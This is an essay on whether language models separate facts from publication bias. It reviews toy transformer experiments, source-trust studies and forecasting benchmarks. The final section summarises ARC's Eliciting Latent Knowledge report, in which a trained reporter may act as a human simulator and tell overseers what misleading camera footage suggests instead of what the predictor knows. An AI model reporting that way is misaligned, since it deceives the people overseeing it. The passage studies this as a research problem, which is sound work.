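For one machine with three hidden states, the probabilities that such a reader can arrive at form a fractal inside a triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on this machine's output and looked for the fractal in its 64-dimensional activations. Linear regression found it in two of those dimensions. The pattern vanished when they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which input, so it was not an artifact of the regression. Another machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the transformer's internal states matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31).

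A network trained only on the next token can therefore retain distinctions that matter only later. This supports the idea that a network could keep facts and selection apart, because a true claim and a false one may lead to nearly the same next abstract but very different replications.

The same theory also implies that training rewards a network for keeping facts and selection apart only when this improves prediction. Infinitely many machines can produce the same text, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent the smallest of them. Suppose some fields in a corpus resemble world A and others world B, the two earlier examples with the same share of positive papers. If the corpus contains only verdicts, the smallest machine has no state that marks which kind of field a paper comes from. If it also contains reports of replications, which succeed more often in world B, the best predictor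 has to tell the two kinds of field apart.

These machines had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Real language would need far more states than a network can represent, so a real network has to compress them, and nobody knows what gets lost. It would probably first lose the distinctions that improve its predictions least, and knowing the fact behind a heavily selected literature improves them little. The experiments also studied only belief states, which a network infers while it reads a single sequence. They did not examine its parameters, where its estimate of a well-known antidepressant's effect would have built up over the whole of training.

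### Separate habits for each genre

On a rival account, the network learns separately how journal abstracts and regulators' reviews usually describe the drug, without forming a shared estimate of the drug itself.

Training directly rewards a network for recognizing genre. If a network reads equal numbers of journal verdicts (94% positive) and FDA verdicts (51% positive) on the antidepressant trials, knowing which kind of document it is reading saves about 0.18 bits per verdict. That is more than knowing the facts saved in either part of the example above, and the network needs no belief about whether any drug works to get this saving.

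The two accounts, a shared estimate and separate habits, predict the same output for a famous drug with plenty of text in every genre, but different outputs for a drug that has appeared in only one. Suppose the network has read regulators' reviews that make clear which of several new drugs work, and must now continue journal abstracts about those drugs. With a shared estimate and the rates in the table, it would give a positive verdict a 94% chance for the drugs that work and 71% for the rest. With separate habits, it would give about 83% for all of them. A large network could easily use shared estimates for some subjects and separate habits for others.

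Some evidence suggests that transformers tend to track separate parts instead of storing every combination. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so nothing in the text showed that there were five. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes 10. The trained networks used about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. When the processes did not separate cleanly, the networks still began by tracking them separately, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and only gradually added dimensions for the connections between them.

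A reader who sees only printed papers cannot cleanly separate a fact from the process that selected it. Suppose that a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that its journal is as likely to print everything as to print only one in ten negative results. After a positive paper appears, the probability that the claim is true rises to 63%, and the probability that the journal is selective rises to 67%. These two probabilities don't show how the beliefs depend on each other. The 63% should fall to 57% if the reader then learns that the journal is selective, or rise to 75% if the reader learns that it prints everything.

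Estimates of whether a claim is true and of how a journal selects papers are connected because the reader sees only what the journal printed. In a complete list of trials, with each result and whether a journal printed it, the results would be evidence about the claim and the decisions to print would be evidence about the journal, so two separate estimates would be enough. A network trained mostly on printed papers needs both estimates and the connection between them to predict optimally. The early preference for separate parts could help the network keep the estimates apart, but the result would be a simplification that further training partly undoes.

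### Why a network might track truth

Some researchers have asked a narrower question, whether anything in training would lead a network to distinguish true statements from false ones. In an influential earlier answer, Joshi and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks learn to imitate types of speaker, or "personas", some truthful and some not. Writing style helps identify the persona, and the formal sentences in an encyclopedia are accurate more often than the casual ones on social media. Such a network would need to represent who is writing more than what is true, so the persona account is close to the account of separate habits.

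Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed the stylistic clues. They started from the hypothesis that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. To check this, they used 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or something in between. About 2.1% of the events with a certain label were false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from one article would both be false 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that, 0.09%. This evidence is weaker than it looks because labels of this type describe how a text presents an event. A correct report that a strike did not take place also counts as "certainly false", so the clustering may partly reflect denials appearing near other denials.

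The toy data are easier to interpret. Each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "the capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are drawn at random from a list of A attributes. A network that has memorised the correct attributes can therefore use a wrong first attribute to predict that the second will be random too.

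The value of this clue follows from a short calculation. A network that ignores it does best to give the right second attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A, and each of the others (1 − ρ)/A. A network that uses the clue perfectly pays no penalty on the true examples and log₂A on the false ones. As A grows, the difference between their average penalties approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

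If half the examples are true, using the clue lowers the loss by one bit per example. If 90% are true, a network that ignores the clue gives every example a 90% chance of being true, which adds 0.15 bits of loss on each true example and 3.32 bits on each false one. Using the clue therefore lowers the average loss by 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 0.47 bits per example. At 99%, the rate in most of the experiments, the reduction is about 0.08 bits.

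Networks learned to use it, but late. Within the first 1,000 batches of training, a one-layer transformer had memorised the attributes, and it gave the memorised answer nearly all the probability even in false examples. A simple classifier could separate true examples from false ones by the network's activations only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network became less confident after a false first attribute. These changes came later when false examples were rarer, and never came when there were none.

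Ravfogel and colleagues identified the mechanism in a simplified version of the network, which in effect subtracts the attribute it reads from the one it has memorised. If the two match, they cancel and leave a shorter vector, so a later step that rescales all vectors to the same length amplifies the network's prediction.

Models trained on ordinary text show some of the same behaviour. When asked which language a person speaks, Llama 3 8B gave the right answer about 4.5 times as much probability after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the average difference between its activations for true and false sentences tended to raise the probability of the right answer again. This fits the hypothesis, but a network that only imitated the writer of the previous sentences would also become less accurate after false ones.

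Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, using its published snapshots. The model had memorised 24% of a set of facts at step 3,000 and 88% by the end, while a classifier's score for telling whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance). The two phases overlapped, and there was no sign that rescaling produced the effect. The toy network therefore shows one way sensitivity to truth can arise, but it may well develop differently in a large model.

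The definition of truth in these experiments matters most for the question of unbiased beliefs. Ravfogel and colleagues define a subject's true attribute as the one that is most frequent in the training data. If most papers report that an ineffective drug works, a network memorises "works" and treats the regulator's correct negative review as a false example. Such a network infers whether a text agrees with the corpus consensus. That may be very useful for capitals and nationalities, where the consensus is right.

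The theory also doesn't deal with missing documents. Every toy example appears in the training text, whether true or false, so nothing has been selected. A network that can tell which statements are false could in principle do better on the 11 unsuccessful antidepressant trials that journals presented as successes, since the regulator's files contradict those articles. But journals never published another 22 unsuccessful trials, so they contain no statements about those trials for a network to classify, and the positive articles they did publish can be entirely accurate.

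### When the errors follow a rule

In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, false answers are random. Publication bias is much more regular, since it nearly always makes treatments look better than they are. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares random errors with errors that follow a rule.

He trained small transformers on 5,000 math problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one condition, the errors were random. In the other, which he calls coherent, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem contained the same mistake, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Correct and incorrect answers were equally common in training, so frequency could not explain any preference the networks showed for the correct ones.

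The latest version of the preprint measures this preference with the share

P(correct) / [P(correct) + the sum of P over every wrong answer that the error generator could produce]

A network that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%. An older measure, pair accuracy, is the percentage of problems on which the network prefers the correct answer to one particular wrong answer.

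| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: pair accuracy | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct answers receive 59.0% of the probability against random errors, a modest preference, and 59.4% on a second set of problems. The networks show no preference for correct answers over coherent errors at any size. The correct answers' share falls slightly below 50% there, mostly because the incorrect solutions are slightly shorter and shorter strings get more probability. The very low shares in the smallest networks don't show a preference for errors either, since those networks also assign probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training.

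Pair accuracy was misleading because random errors were split among many wrong answers, with an average of 12 possible per problem in the table. A network that only matched the frequencies would give 50% to the correct answer and about 4% to each wrong one. It would therefore rate the correct answer as more likely in every comparison, even with no preference for correct answers.

This undid the main argument of the first version, from March 2026. Krestnikov had trained networks on several false rules at once, choosing one at random for each problem. Moving from one rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%, which he took as evidence that networks favour truth because a single correct system is easier to compress than a mixture of false ones. But the correct answer's share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. In another test, he increased the number of constants a false rule had to store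 from 1 to 64. The correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one wrong answer in the training data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against all the wrong answers the rule could give. He has withdrawn three claims: that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors do better than correct answers, and that the preference for correct answers appears at every size.

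The 55.6% in that test is an exception to the main result, because the network favored the correct answers over errors that followed a single simple rule. The rule made only the first multiplication in a solution wrong and left the rest correct. Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference, so we cannot yet say which coherent errors survive training.

A further experiment, with networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, tested whether it matters that the network can predict the error. Each problem's wrong answer came from the same family of about 17 possibilities, but the rule for choosing among them varied. When the choice was random, the correct answers held about 55% to 57% of the probability. When it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, which a network can learn, they held only 43% to 45%. Rules that depended on two or three digits, which are harder to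 learn, gave intermediate shares of about 48% to 49%. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer that the rule selected, by 65% to 35% at 474 million parameters, so the low share doesn't establish that a predictable error becomes more probable than the truth. It may mean only that the networks had become less sure of the correct answers. Krestnikov couldn't separate the two explanations, because he had kept only the ratios of probabilities and had deleted the networks.

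All of these errors are false statements, and both answers to every problem appear in the training data. Selective publication makes one of the answers rarer. The closest result comes from a test in which coherent errors outnumbered correct solutions by four to one. The smallest network preferred the error on 90% of the problems. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because there was only one wrong answer to compare. This suggests that if journals leave out most of the negative results on a drug, a network with no other evidence will favor the results that remain.

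The shared-cause argument depends on whether the network would do better with other evidence to use, and Krestnikov has one suggestive result. He added steps to the problems that checked their answers against another area of mathematics, so that a false rule had consequences elsewhere in the text. Pair accuracy against coherent errors rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest network and from 51% to 61% in the largest of the original four. He has not measured the share for this condition, and he has drawn wrong conclusions from pair accuracy before. If the result is confirmed, it would support the idea that a network favours the truth when several kinds of text depend on it.

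### Learning which sources to trust

A network might also deal with a biased record by learning to give some sources less weight. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a version of this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024). They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model further on two kinds of text. One kind began with one of two tags, each a random string, and then defined an alias, for instance by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. The other kind contained questions and answers about the person behind the alias. The definitions always agreed with the answers when they had the first tag and never when they had the second.

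In a second stage, the model read new definitions, some with each tag, and no questions. It later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, so it had learned to absorb more from that source, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and it shrank when the researchers averaged over more examples at each training step.

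The model's penalty on the definitions themselves was essentially the same for both tags. It predicted definitions from the unreliable source as well as those from the reliable one, but it absorbed less of the unreliable source's content as fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also cite Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who found that a fixed string at the start of useful documents made a model better at answering questions about their contents.

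The reliable tag could also mislead the model. When about 95% of the tags were correct, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain.

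The model also probably did not store facts separately from their sources. A probe on its activations could not identify which tag had introduced an alias, at least with the usual word order of tag, alias and name. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent. But if it is absent, the model learned more from sources it treated as reliable without storing which source each fact came from. It could not then reconsider what it had learned from a biased source, the way a scientist can when she finds out that a journal has been suppressing negative results.

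The effect also depended on word order, appearing only when the person's name came at the end of the definition. If the name came before the alias, the model learned little from either source. This would be unexpected if the model simply stored the fact that the two names refer to the same person. It looks more like the model learned to continue one string with another, as the rival account holds.

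In this experiment, the unreliable source states falsehoods. A journal that omits negative results may never do so, but replications will often fail to confirm its positive results, so a network could learn to treat it like the unreliable tag and absorb less from it. That would be roughly the right correction for positive results but the wrong one for negative results. In the earlier example with ten published tests, a reader who knew the selection rule counted each negative result more heavily against the claim than a reader who didn't, whereas a network that had only learned to trust the journal less would give each negative result less weight. To learn the right correction, it would need training text in which the missing results appear elsewhere, and neither Krasheninnikov and colleagues nor Ravfogel and colleagues nor Krestnikov built such a corpus.

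## Testing the separation by asking questions

A tester without such a corpus can still question existing models. The tester asks a model both what documents will report and what is true, on subjects where the two differ and the tester has answer keys to both questions. If the model gives the same answer to both, it is repeating the record, or at least its answers don't show anything else it may contain.

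### Colours

Researchers tried an early version of this test on colours. Writers mention the unusual and leave out what everyone expects, so English text often mentions black sheep, and a model that relied on word counts could get the usual colour of sheep wrong. In 2021, Paik and colleagues compared language models' answers with word counts and with the judgments of people who had seen the objects. They found that the models amplified this reporting bias. In 2022, Liu and colleagues found that much larger models, such as GPT-3, partly overcame the bias and came closer to human judgments of typical colours.

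Missing studies are harder to correct for than skewed word counts. Text may mention black sheep too often, but it also includes children's books, farming manuals and remarks about wool, from which a network can learn the usual color of sheep. People also tend to mention the unusual in much the same way for most objects, so a network can learn this habit from familiar objects and apply it to the rest. But when no journal publishes a failed trial, there may be no text about it anywhere, and textbooks and news stories about the drug rely on the published trials. How studies are selected for publication also varies between fields. Anyone can check a model's answer about sheep by looking at some, but checking its answers about a drug requires replications or a regulator's files.

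### Three questions about one study

For published research, the tester starts with a study's hypothesis, participants, measurements and size, but not its result. The tester then asks the model three questions, each in a separate conversation so that one answer can't influence the next.

- The paper question: if a journal publishes this study, what effect will the article report?
- The replication question: if another team repeats the study under a preregistered plan (one it has fixed publicly in advance) and reports whatever it finds, what effect will it report?
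- The effect question: what is the true effect?

The tester scores the answer to the paper question against the article and the answer to the replication question against the replication. A common score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over many studies. Nobody observes the true effect, so the tester scores the answer to the effect question against a substitute, such as the pooled result of replications in many laboratories. With 5,000 people per group, the standard error of the pooled effect size is only 0.02.

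Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the test includes three designs. Two of the studies go to the journal from the earlier example, which prints only significant positive results. They have 50 and 200 people per group, and the true effect is 0.2 in both. The other study is a registered report, a format in which the journal accepts a study before anyone knows the result. It has 50 people per group and a true effect of 0.5. (The format makes a large difference in practice. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, against 44% of registered reports.)

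All three models in the table answer the paper question correctly by giving the average published effect. The last three columns show their answers to the replication question.

| Design | Average effect in print | True effect and average replication | Model that repeats the record | Model that halves everything | Model that adjusts for selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per group, selective journal | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
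| 200 per group, selective journal | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 50 per group, registered report | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The model that halves everything has learned that published effects tend to be too large. It is off by only 0.05 on small studies in the selective journal, so it would look accurate on a test made up of such studies. But it is off by 0.25 on the registered report, and its average error over all three designs is 0.12, hardly better than the 0.13 of the model that repeats the record. The test therefore has to include studies subject to different strengths of selection. The most useful are pairs like the small study and the registered report, which have the same published effect but different true effects.

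The replication question and the effect question have the same answers in this table because replications average out to the true effect. Yes-or-no versions of the two questions can have different answers. For the small study, a model would be right to give only a 20% chance of a successful replication, as calculated earlier, and a high probability that the treatment has some effect.

Good answers to all three questions would not be conclusive. Replication reports are a genre too, and a network that learns each genre separately could learn that they contain smaller effects than original articles. So before showing the model any result, the tester should also tell it that the selective journal now accepts studies without knowing their results. For the small study, the answer to the paper question should then drop from 0.50 to 0.20. The answer to the effect question should stay the same, because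 the journal's policy doesn't change how well the treatment works.

Once the model has seen a published result, its answer to the effect question should depend on the journal's publication policy. After seeing a positive paper, it should lower its probability that the claim is true if it learns that the journal is selective, and raise it if it learns that the journal prints everything. A model could get the direction of these changes right just from having read criticism of journals. Getting their sizes right across many unfamiliar cases would be much better evidence that it combines an estimate of the fact with an estimate of the selection.

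### Leaked results and changes of wording

If a replication's results were in a model's training data, the model can recall them instead of forecasting them. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review the use of language models as stand-ins for experimental participants. They point out that if test cases appear in the training data, the test overstates how well the model will do on new ones.

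If the training text includes the original article, the model will do better on the paper question, and the article's inflated figure may also raise its estimate of the true effect. Including the replication is worse for this test, because the model can answer the replication and effect questions by quoting it. The model will then appear to separate facts from selection even if it has no estimate of its own.

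The safest test cases are studies whose results came out after the model's training data ended. Hullman and colleagues also suggest using models whose training data can be inspected, but the developers of the largest models usually disclose only a cut-off date. As a simple further check, a tester could give the model a study's authors and year but not its design. If the forecasts are still accurate, the model probably learned the study's results in training.

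A separate problem is that small changes in a prompt's wording can change a model's answer. *OptimismBench* (2026) measures one such effect by asking pairs of inverse questions about 60 scenarios. Of 16 models, 14 leaned towards good outcomes, with Mistral Large at +12.2 on the benchmark's scale. The other two, both from Anthropic, leaned towards bad outcomes, with Claude Opus at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet at −7.7. The further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant reduced the bias in all five pairs of Qwen models but made all four pairs of Llama models more optimistic.

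These models presumably learned from much the same scientific literature, yet they lean in different directions. A general tendency to predict success is therefore poor evidence that a model has absorbed publication bias. A better test compares answers within one model by subtracting its estimate of the true effect from the published effect it expects. The subtraction removes any habit that raises both answers by the same amount, but it won't remove the habit if the words "true effect" make an assistant more cautious. The tester should therefore word the question in several ways, such as asking what a study of the whole population would show.

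### Forecasts of survey experiments

Published experiments cover only parts of this procedure. In July 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues reported in *Nature* on 70 preregistered survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and about 119,000 participants. Results from preregistered experiments are probably less selected than those in ordinary articles, so forecasting them is closer to answering the replication question than the paper question.

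The researchers gave GPT-4 profiles of invented participants, with details such as age, education and party, together with the text and questions that real participants had seen. GPT-4 then estimated how each invented participant would respond. The researchers forecast the treatment's effect by comparing these simulated answers between conditions, rather than by asking GPT-4 for the effect.

The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. The earlier working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. The *Nature* article likewise reports high correlations for studies that had not been published or posted by the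 cut-off date, so memorization can't explain the result. Such checks are rare. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 comparisons between models and human participants in which only this project tested new scenarios.

GPT-4 was much less accurate about how large the effects were. In a commentary on the article, Bickley, a researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, notes that the model's estimates were about twice the actual sizes. He adds that combining its forecasts with human ones gave better results than either alone.

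A correlation cannot reveal this error, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. In the made-up example above, the model that repeats the record and the model that halves everything would have the same correlation with the replications. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasts of effect sizes in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the results was 0.89 for GPT-4's forecasts, 0.87 for those of 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's. A model that repeated an inflated literature could do as well as GPT-4 on this test if the literature inflated every effect by roughly the same factor.

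Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 606 effects from 15 megastudies (very large studies that compare many treatments at once). The correlations were lower, though similar to those of experts.

### Why the forecast effects were too large

Publication bias could explain the twofold overestimate. GPT-4 learned from a literature in which effects are too large, and the researchers compared its forecasts with experiments that had gone through less selection. In the made-up example, a model that repeats the published record overestimates the small study's effect by a factor of 2.5, so selection can easily produce a twofold overestimate.

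But publication bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Hullman and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues, who had models simulate the participants in 156 published psychology and management experiments. The simulated effects were larger on average than those in the original studies. If the models had only learned the literature's inflated effects, the simulated effects should have been the same size as the published ones.

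Part of the excess may come from the simulation. In several of the comparisons that Hullman and colleagues review, simulated participants gave less varied answers than people did. Effect sizes are measured in standard deviations, so the same difference between averages produces a larger effect size when answers vary less. Suppose two averages differ by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. The effect size is 0.2 if people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, but 0.4 if simulated answers with the same averages have a standard deviation of 0.75.

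Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, saw this happen when they changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 simulated effects were larger than 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. In the replication project they used for comparison, no effect was larger than 2.0, even in the original studies. The simulated effects mostly shrank as the temperature rose.

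Low variation inflates standardized effects but not plain differences between averages. Simulated participants might also react too strongly, which would inflate both measures. A model processes every word of a message, whereas some survey participants barely read it. If half of the real participants ignored the message, the real effect would be half the simulated one even without publication bias.

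Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, a German newspaper report on the *Nature* study. People don't make forecasts by simulating a sample of participants, so overestimates can arise without the simulation method. It is also unclear whether the literature caused their error, because anyone who reads a description of a treatment may pay it more attention than the participants did, and so expect it to have a larger effect.

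Better simulations won't necessarily settle the question. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues finetuned models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 experiments. On new studies, their strongest model matched the distribution of human answers 36% better. Finetuning can therefore improve the usual method, but this kind of data could correct both unrealistic participants and inflated expectations at the same time.

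A tester could learn more by asking the same model for the effect sizes directly. If it still overestimated them, simulated participants could not be the cause. Comparing fields would also help, because publication bias should produce larger overestimates where journals select more strongly. The simulation method probably explains some of the twofold error, but nobody has measured how much of the rest comes from the literature.

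### Predicting or carrying out a replication

The replication question can be put in yes-or-no form by asking whether a finding will replicate. Saynova and colleagues used 14 of the 28 studies in Many Labs 2, a project that repeated published studies, mostly with larger samples. Nine of the 14 had replicated. For each experimental set-up, four models filled in the questionnaire 1,000 times, and the researchers ran the original statistical tests on the answers. They counted a significant effect in the original direction in the simulated sample as a prediction that the study would replicate.

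The main F1 scores for the predictions range from 0.55 for Qwen 2 7B to 0.77 for Mistral 7B. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted successes that were real) and recall (the share of real successes that the model predicted). Mistral's score is based on 11 studies, because the others yielded too many unusable answers. Its precision and recall imply that it got eight of the 11 right. A rule that predicted success every time would have got seven right, with an F1 of 0.78.

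The test is too small to show much. Also, when a model's answers were too uniform to calculate an effect, the researchers counted this as a prediction that the study would not replicate, which gave the model credit for a failure of the method. The results of Many Labs 2 came out in 2018, years before these models, so the training text may well have included them.

Even with more studies, this method would measure whether simulated participants show an effect. They could fail to show one because the original finding was a fluke, or because the model imitates people badly in that situation. The method also doesn't involve asking the model what a journal would have published.

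*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out a replication. Each agent is given a paper and one of its claims, and has to look for new data, plan and run an analysis, and decide whether the result meets preregistered criteria for success. Human teams had already run replications of all 39 claims, which come from the social and behavioural sciences, and 20 had met the criteria. The agents were good at designing and running the analyses but struggled to find new data.

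An agent that reaches the right verdict this way has worked it out from new data, so its verdict doesn't show what the model expected beforehand. A tester could instead ask the three questions about the same 39 claims before giving the model any data. The sample would still be small, so a model that guessed could easily get anywhere between 34% and 66% right.

### Probabilities for biological hypotheses

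*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) asks models directly how likely a hypothesis is to be true. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 cases from three areas of biology. In one area, a hypothesis might be that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The other two areas cover which genes cancer cells need and which genetic variants affect human traits. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some not, and gives a probability that an experiment testing the hypothesis directly supports it. The researchers withhold that experiment's result and use it as the answer key.

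GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen supported hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the models' probabilities were poor, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for supported, 0 for unsupported). Lower is better, and neither model did significantly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%. On *SciPredict*, a benchmark from Scale Labs about experiments in the natural sciences, frontier models matched human experts in accuracy but were likewise poor at judging when their predictions were reliable.

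On EDB-Bio, the models underestimated how often experiments would support the hypotheses. This counts against the simple idea that a literature of mostly positive results makes models expect every experiment to work, since that would lead them to overestimate the success rate.

It doesn't show that the models lack that optimism, because Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that exactly half of them had support. The share in ordinary laboratory work may be much lower, since a given drug probably leaves most genes largely unaffected. Suppose 10% of such hypotheses are true. Choosing equal numbers of true and false ones multiplies the odds of each hypothesis by nine. A hypothesis with a 25% chance of being true in the laboratory has odds of 1 to 3, which become 3 to 1 in the benchmark, or 75%. A model that correctly assigns it 25% for the laboratory would look far too pessimistic on the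 benchmark.

The benchmark's equal split between true and false hypotheses could even hide a model's optimism. If 10% of the laboratory's hypotheses were true and a model expected 20%, it would expect twice as many successes as there are, but its probabilities would still look too low against the benchmark's 50%.

Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%. Calibration improved modestly, but the models ranked the hypotheses less well. So either the assumed starting rate was not the only problem, or the models couldn't combine the instruction properly with the evidence.

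The evidence in EDB-Bio also differs from the evidence journals publish. Two of its three sources are large laboratory screens, which record measurements whether or not anyone would write an article about them. A model's predictions might therefore be realistic for gene measurements in a database but too optimistic for drug trials.

The models also changed their probabilities too much after each result. The worst was an open model called Qwen3, which made changes about eight times as large as the outcomes justified when it answered without reasoning first. A reader who ignores publication bias makes a related mistake, reacting too much to positive papers and too little to negative ones. A version of the benchmark in which some of the results came from a selective journal could test whether models do this too.

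Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 further, using proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters can do best only by stating the probability they actually hold. The squared penalty in the Brier score has this property. If an event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. The trained models, called Ibis0, all had Brier scores below 0.25 in every area. The best version, which used a different proper rule, reached 0.177 with an AUROC of 0.820, ahead of both frontier models.

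A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities for whatever outcome the trainer treats as correct. In EDB-Bio, that outcome is the result of an experiment. If trainers used journal articles' conclusions instead, a model trained with the same rule would learn to give the antidepressant trials a 94% chance of success.

The improvement carried over only partly to new material. When the researchers trained a version on two areas and tested it on the third, it kept 70% of its Brier score performance on the drug experiments but only 26% on the genetic variants. Its probabilities stayed at about the right level, but its ability to rank the hypotheses did not transfer. Igoe and colleagues note that this may be because half the hypotheses in each area were true. A model that had learned only this proportion would give the right average probability in a new area without being able to tell which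 hypotheses there were true.

### Registered clinical trials

Clinical trials would allow a more direct test, because registries list trials before anyone knows how they will turn out. In April 2026, Lee proposed taking 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry. Lee would give several models only what was known at the start of each trial, such as the drug, the disease and the design, and have them estimate its chance of success. Lee predicts that the models will overestimate the chances of trials that failed. The proposal contains no data, and nobody appears to have published results from such a test.

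Some work addresses the easier problem of telling likely successes from likely failures. Yu (2024) considered whether language models could predict a clinical trial's chance of success. Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes* reports on a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that the two companies trained further on scientific literature and the findings of 430 trials. By the companies' account, its AUROC on a blinded set of studies rose from 0.65 to 0.84. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks the trials, so a model could overstate every trial's chance of success by 20 percentage points and still get the same score.

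Lee's main measure also needs a change. Suppose 40% of the trials succeed and a forecaster with no other information gives every trial a 40% chance of success. The failed trials then get 40% too, although the forecaster isn't optimistic. To detect optimism, the tester has to compare the average forecast over all the trials with the share that succeeded.

If models turned out to be too optimistic, the cause could be something other than the literature, such as an assistant's habit of giving encouraging answers. Lee suggests comparing medical fields to tell these causes apart. If the literature is the cause, the overestimate should be largest in fields where the share of positive results in journals most exceeds the share of registered trials that succeed.

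Lee also proposes giving models the results of related trials before they make a forecast, with only successes in one condition and both successes and failures in another. He expects that seeing only successes will make the forecasts worse. A tester could add a third condition, which shows the model only successes but tells it that someone removed the failures. A model that distinguishes the facts from how they were selected should then raise its forecast much less than one that treats the list as complete. The tester would have to find the outcomes of trials that never posted results, because otherwise the answer key would also be a selected record.

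## Why a trained reporter may give the consensus instead of the fact

The questions and answers used to score a model can also train a reporter, a component that reads a model's internal state and answers questions about the world. But a reporter can match every one of those answers by learning what the people who wrote them would say.

### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem. In its example, an AI operates the sensors and machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people.

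Some plans look good only because they make the camera footage misleading. If a thief puts up a screen that shows an untouched diamond, the predicted footage is what the owner hopes to see. But to predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen. The reporter is meant to reveal this by using the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

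Engineers can train the reporter only on scenes that people understand well enough to label, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the scene into human terms, so it answers "no" if the predictor represents a theft. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would conclude, so it answers "yes" whenever the footage convincingly shows a diamond. Their answers differ only when the footage would mislead a person.

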